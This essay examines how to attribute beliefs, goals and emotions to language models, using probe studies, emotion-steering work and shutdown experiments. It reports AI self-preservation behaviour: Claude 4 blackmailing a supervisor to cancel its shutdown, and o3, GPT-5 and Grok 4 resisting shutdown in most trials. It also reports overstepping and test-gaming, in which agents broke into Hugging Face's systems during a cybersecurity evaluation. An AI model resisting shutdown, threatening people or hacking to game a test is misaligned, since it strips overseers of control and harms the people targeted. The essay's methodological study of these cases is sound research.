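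On Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it has them, even if it has no separate internal part for each one. He recalled a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, but the program had no rule telling it to bring the queen out early, and the habit came from rules about other things.

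When we ascribe a goal to a program, we imply more than a record of its past moves. Saying that a chess program usually moves its queen early describes a habit, while saying that it is trying to win also implies that it will change its plan when an opponent blocks it, and will give up its queen if that leads to checkmate. If two players agree that whoever loses all their pieces first wins, an ordinary chess program will go on protecting its pieces, so at most it is trying to win at ordinary chess. We can therefore ask over what range of changes the ascription still holds or, in Woodward's terms, is invariant.

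The intentional stance can also become too flexible. If a model shuts down when told to, we can say it wanted to obey, and if it doesn't, we can say it wanted to survive. Popper complained that Adler's followers explained opposite actions in this way. To avoid this, we have to say in advance what else a model would do if it had a given desire.

### What would count as a belief?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask for more than successful prediction before attributing beliefs to a large language model (LLM). They would attribute beliefs to a model if it internally marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, and uses these marks to work out its output.

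They look inside models because the usual methods of finding out what people believe don't work on them. For example, an experimenter can pay people for honest forecasts. Under one scheme, someone who gives rain a probability of $x$ receives $1 - (1 - x)^2$ dollars if it rains and $1 - x^2$ dollars if it doesn't. If she really thinks the chance of rain is 70 per cent and says so, she can expect

$$0.7 \times (1 - 0.3^2) + 0.3 \times (1 - 0.7^2) = 0.79$$

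dollars. If she exaggerates and says 100 per cent, she can expect only 70 cents. This gives her a reason to be honest, but a model can't receive the money, and it is unclear that it would care.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could have beliefs even if it only predicts the next piece of text. They say that researchers who doubt this confuse what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet people keep track of the truth about some things, partly because this helps them have descendants. A model might likewise keep track of the truth because this helps it predict text. Their argument answers the objection, but we still need evidence that any model keeps track of the truth.

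One requirement is that the marks be mostly right on subjects the model can be expected to know about, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs well. Researchers look for such marks with a probe, a small separate program that predicts from the model's activations whether a sentence is true. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to do this well, but none of their sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently detected something that correlates with truth only in simple sentences.

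Another requirement is coherence. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris isn't in France, and changing the order of two facts in a sentence shouldn't change how strongly it believes them. Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe could also give fairly coherent answers, so coherence isn't enough either.

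Herrmann and Levinstein also want a model to mark truth in the same way across subjects, which they call uniformity. They admit that this requirement is partly for our convenience, because a method that has worked on questions about cities is most useful if we can then apply it to questions whose answers we don't know. They report weak evidence against uniformity. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were negated.

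Finally, the model has to use the marks. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. An engineer then edits the activation that supposedly marks "umbrellas keep people dry" as true, so that it marks the sentence as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it used the mark as a belief. If it still recommends the umbrella, the activation may have carried information that the recommendation didn't depend on.

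This test is harder to interpret than one for grammar. If an engineer changes a word's representation from singular to plural, the model should predict "are" instead of "is". But the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs would help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, but the two would say different things. So researchers have to assume something about the model's goals to predict what an edited belief will do. If the prediction fails, they can blame that assumption, as Meehl's psychologist could blame the questionnaire.

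Those early probes mostly tested whether researchers could read a belief, but it also matters whether the model uses it. In the 2026 experiment where a sentence named an expert's choice, one direction identified the choice almost perfectly, yet the model's explanation hardly changed when Eftekharizadeh erased that direction.

By these standards, the chess program has no internal belief that its queen should come out early. Dennett would reply that it doesn't need one. The two accounts suit different purposes. Someone who wants to beat the program only has to know what it will do. But Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and gives respectable reasons for its recommendations while relying on race or gender. An employer needs to know whether the model uses the reasons it gives. Changing the candidates' names would reveal some kinds of discrimination, but not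 which of its stated reasons the model used.

### Do models resist being shut down?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses two experiments that seem to cast doubt on a common reply to worries about dangerous AI systems, that people could turn them off. In one, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

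Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI, ran the other experiment. Its researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model received a message saying that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

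A goal of survival could explain why these models resisted shutdown, but so could the goal of finishing their task, since they couldn't finish it if they were shut down.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to separate these explanations. Its paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar set-up, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to collect maths problems and submit all the answers at the end. At the third problem, the model was told that asking for the next one would shut it down. The researchers varied what they told it and ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

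| What the model was told | Episodes in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

These figures cover only immediate compliance, so they aren't comparable with Palisade's. If Gemini looked at a file first and then complied, Google DeepMind counted that as a failure. In the first version, for example, Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its work. The two clarified versions also worked every time on o3 and o4-mini, with 500 episodes each. If the episodes are independent, a thousand successes in a row make a failure rate above about 0.3 per cent unlikely, though they don't prove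 that a model will never resist.

The last row of the table is the best evidence against a strong drive to survive. A model that valued its survival for its own sake should still resist shutdown after finishing the task, but the resistance disappeared once the task was done. This is what we would expect if the model resisted only because shutdown would interrupt the task.

The researchers concluded that Gemini had resisted because its instructions conflicted and it didn't know which to put first, but their evidence for this is weaker. The instruction that worked also told Gemini to keep asking for the next problem, because it had sometimes stopped doing anything, believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. The new wording therefore changed at least two things, so it was fat-handed, like a test of self-control that also frustrates people.

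Even a cleaner change might not have shown that ambiguity caused the resistance. Suppose tired workers have been leaving early, and they all stay once their manager tells them that staying until five takes priority over everything else. They may have left because they were tired and stayed because a firm enough order outweighed their tiredness, so we wouldn't conclude that they had been leaving because their instructions were unclear. Similarly, Gemini could have resisted because it was inclined to protect its task, and complied because it was more strongly inclined to follow clear orders.

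Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the simple warning, its written reasoning was about needing to complete its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. This gives some support to Google DeepMind's explanation that Gemini was pursuing the task rather than its own survival, though a model's account of its reasons can leave out what influenced it.

### What the replies dispute

Palisade also tried clarifying its instructions, with less success. According to Thorstad, telling models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered the figure to 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent when the researchers said that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

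Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording in its own set-up and found that it worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording. The team took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording. They accept that both sets of results are consistent with a mild preference for survival, but think this experiment is too noisy to measure one.

A commenter on the article objected that the researchers were looking for the wrong thing. The long-standing worry is instrumental convergence. Staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so a system may avoid shutdown without valuing survival for its own sake. On this view, Gemini recognised that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. The commenter expected that models trained more on long tasks would reason this way more often, and that nobody could write an instruction to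 cover every harmful shortcut in advance.

One of the researchers replied that the results show at most a narrow form of this reasoning, in which a model avoids shutdown because being shut down would stop it from finishing a particular task, and don't show that training has given models a general tendency to preserve themselves. The commenter answered that the narrow form is itself the worry, because a system that thinks harder will notice that staying on is useful for many tasks.

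They seem to agree about what Gemini did in the experiment but disagree about how far the explanation extends. The experiment can't settle that because it used only one kind of task. Thorstad adds that a real agent may have several goals at once. If it also wants to respect people's preferences, the fact that staying on would help with one goal doesn't show that it will resist being turned off.

His example of a dog helps explain why obeying an instruction is weak evidence of what a model prefers without one. He asks his dog to drop something disgusting, and it does. Other things being equal, the dog would rather eat the thing, but it prefers to drop it once asked. If we saw the dog only when it was obeying, we might wrongly conclude that it had never wanted to eat the thing. Similarly, a model that always obeys a clear shutdown order could have a preference for staying on that shows only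 when nobody has given an order.

A more sensitive test would therefore leave out the order. After finishing its task, a model could choose between a command that ended its own session and one that ended an unrelated program. If it consistently avoided ending its own session, even when researchers swapped the names of the commands, that would be evidence of a preference that neither an unfinished task nor ambiguous instructions could explain. Researchers could also train a goal into a model instead of writing it in the instructions, and test whether the model resisted shutdown when nothing in its prompt conflicted with complying.

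Thorstad thinks the existing results are far from showing that future systems will resist shutdown when they are about to cause a catastrophe. No model in Palisade's study could have done serious harm, and most of the resistance that continued despite explicit instructions came from Grok 4. This assessment of the evidence seems right. But Google DeepMind also treats the original finding as a real warning. A user can't foresee every conflict between instructions, and an agent that misunderstands which instruction takes priority can do damage without wanting anything for itself.

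### Steering an emotion

Researchers who study goals mostly change what a model reads, while those who study emotions have tried changing its activations directly. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) notes that models say they are happy to help or sorry for a mistake, and sometimes seem frustrated when a task goes badly. It suggests this happens because companies train models to act like a character with human traits, which might lead the models to develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

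The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. Stanford's Luo Lab explains, in an account for neuroscientists, that emotions give people a compact vocabulary for describing situations, feelings and behaviour, so they are a natural thing to look for in a model trained on human writing.

Researchers found directions in the model's activations that correspond to different emotions. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, by an outside researcher, summarises the evidence. The directions are active in contexts where the emotion would be appropriate, they predict what the model prefers, and steering along them changes its behaviour.

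The first two findings are what Joshi and colleagues call associations, while the third comes from an intervention. The third finding is therefore the most important for the claim that emotion concepts affect behaviour, but it could mislead us about which concept has the effect.

A simple way to find a direction for fear is to average a model's activations over many stories about frightened people, and subtract the average over other stories:

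$$v_{\text{fear}} = \bar{h}_{\text{frightened}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other}}$$

But frightened people in stories are usually in danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one activation goes up by 1 when a character is afraid and another goes up by 1 when a character is in danger. If 80 per cent of the frightened characters are in danger and 20 per cent of the others are, then

$$v_{\text{fear}} = (1,\; 0.8 - 0.2) = (1,\; 0.6)$$

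Steering the model by five times this direction raises the fear activation by 5 and the danger activation by 3. If the model then becomes more cautious, we can't tell whether the increase in fear activation or in danger activation caused it. Steering along a random direction as a control wouldn't help, because a random direction would probably contain little of either.

Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem with a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts. If a text's mood and topic always change together, the method will find a mixture of the two, and researchers can separate them only with examples in which one changes and the other doesn't. To separate fear from danger, researchers could include stories about firefighters who are calm in danger and musicians who are nervous but safe. If danger is equally common among frightened and other characters, the direction for fear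 will not include it. Researchers would need to do the same for other things that accompany fear, such as urgency and uncertainty.

Steering a model can therefore be just as "fat-handed" as showing people a frightening film, meaning that both can change more than the state they target. Engineers can, however, look for a new steering direction with fewer side effects.

Even if a direction represented only fear, we would still not know whose fear it represented. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a pattern of activations, from its content, which is what the pattern represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use the word "feature" for both. When a frightened user asks for help, an active fear direction might represent the user's state, the mood of the conversation, or the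 tone of the model's next reply.

Steering the model along the direction can help distinguish these possibilities. If the direction represents the user's fear, steering should make the model more likely to describe the user as frightened. If it sets the tone of the reply, the model should write more nervously even to a cheerful user. If both happen, the direction has more than one role. Neither result would show that the model feels anything, because a program can use the concept of fear without being afraid, as a novelist can when describing a character.

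*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* describes an attempt to find similar directions in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model whose weights are public. Its author couldn't repeat Anthropic's experiments directly because Anthropic hadn't released its code or the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Finding similar directions in Llama would support the general claim that language models develop them. Failing to find them would be only weak evidence against Anthropic's findings about Claude, because a small model might represent emotions differently.

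### Why did the agents do it?

Motives are harder to establish outside a planned experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents seemed mainly motivated to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

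This is a claim about what caused a single event, so it raises the same difficulties as explaining the one office worker's behaviour. It implies that the agents would have behaved differently if they had already known how the scoring worked. Investigators can look for evidence in what the agents wrote to each other and what they did with the information they obtained. An agent that looked for the scoring rules and ignored the answers would be stronger evidence for METR's view than one that only wrote about the scoring rules.

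The two motives are also less distinct than they sound, because an agent might want to understand the scoring, or to have the answers, only to get a higher score. METR's finding would then be about the means the agents chose, and their goal could be the same on either account.

Rerunning the test in a sealed simulation could help to separate the possibilities. The table shows what we might expect from three rival motives.

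| Change to the test | The agents want to understand the scoring | They want the answers | They want a high score by any means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the scoring fully at the start | Fewer attacks | No change | Fewer attacks, if they can now succeed honestly |
| Provide the answers at the start | No change | Fewer attacks | Fewer attacks |
| Explain the scoring and say that this round doesn't count | Fewer attacks | No change | Fewer attacks |

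The pattern across the rows distinguishes all three explanations, though no single row does. If none of the changes made a difference, we would have to consider other explanations, for instance that the agents explored any system they could reach.

The number of agents involved is less informative than it looks. METR reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. But if one agent suggested investigating the scoring and hundreds of others took up the suggestion, their messages would all mention the same motive without being independent evidence for it. What one agent does affects the rest, as in the office where some workers cover the phones for others, so researchers would have to rerun the whole group many times and count each run as one observation.

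### Lessons from the apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, argues that research on whether AI systems scheme (secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend) is repeating the mistakes of psychologists' attempts to teach sign language to apes in the 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Some people took this as a new compound word, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird.

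The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences. When he studied video recordings of the lessons, he found that Nim's teachers had often made the same signs just before Nim did. Nim seemed to be copying them to get what he wanted. The striking examples of Nim's signing were real, but people had collected them without checking how often he produced meaningless sequences or what he did when nobody prompted him.

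Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in some studies of scheming. The researchers describe a striking transcript and attribute a human motive to the model without comparing its behaviour with a suitable control condition. Often they don't state a hypothesis that the result could have contradicted. The blackmail experiment is open to the same criticism if we read it as evidence that Claude 4 wanted to survive. The natural control is to change the emails so that the supervisor plans to shut down a different system. If the model still made threats, a desire to survive couldn't fully explain its behaviour.

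The criticism applies less well to the research on shutdown. Palisade tested thirteen models and varied the instructions, and Google DeepMind then added a condition in which shutdown didn't interrupt the task. Research on apes went roughly the same way when Terrace used his recordings to reconsider what Nim was doing, though the re-examination took months for shutdown instead of years.

Researchers who publish striking transcripts can reply that they only wanted to show what can happen. If a company claims that its model never threatens people, a single threat refutes the claim, whatever caused it. Even a rare failure can matter a great deal when millions of people use a model, and researchers don't need a control group to report one.

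That is a good defence of reporting the behaviour, but it doesn't extend to the motive. One threat is enough to show that a model can make threats. Nobody can tell from the transcript alone that the model made the threat *in order to survive*, because that requires a comparison with how it behaves when the emails don't put it at risk.

### Running the same afternoon again

Such comparisons are much easier with models than with people. Nobody can repeat the office worker's afternoon without the tiredness. But a model starts each new conversation in the same state, unless its developers have given it a memory. Google DeepMind could therefore run Gemini through the same afternoon a thousand times, with only chance events differing, and then change one paragraph of its instructions.

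A thousand reruns show precisely how Gemini responds to one set of maths problems and one shutdown message, but very little about what it would do in a company's accounts department. To support a claim about a model's goals, researchers need many different situations in which they can make the same kind of prediction from the supposed goal. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the study of behaviour as a poor substitute for looking inside a network. Careful tests of where a behaviour breaks down can suggest which mechanisms to look for.

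People are easier to interpret than models partly because we share a biology with them, and often a culture. This gives us good reasons to think that someone who trembles and runs away is afraid. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we have no such common ground with models. A model trained on millions of descriptions of frightened people may write like a frightened person for reasons unrelated to fear. This is easy to forget when the model gives a fluent first-person account of what it wanted.

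Models may also notice that they are in an experiment. Google DeepMind examined the episodes in which Gemini hadn't complied and found that in 33 per cent of them the model had wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The figure was 89 per cent in the smaller number of failures that occurred after an advance warning. Another copy of Gemini classified the episodes, and people checked a sample. Human volunteers also try to guess what an experiment is about, but they seldom doubt that their surroundings are real. Telling a model that it will be wiped and replaced tests its desire to survive only if it believes the message, so researchers first need a good way of measuring what it believes.
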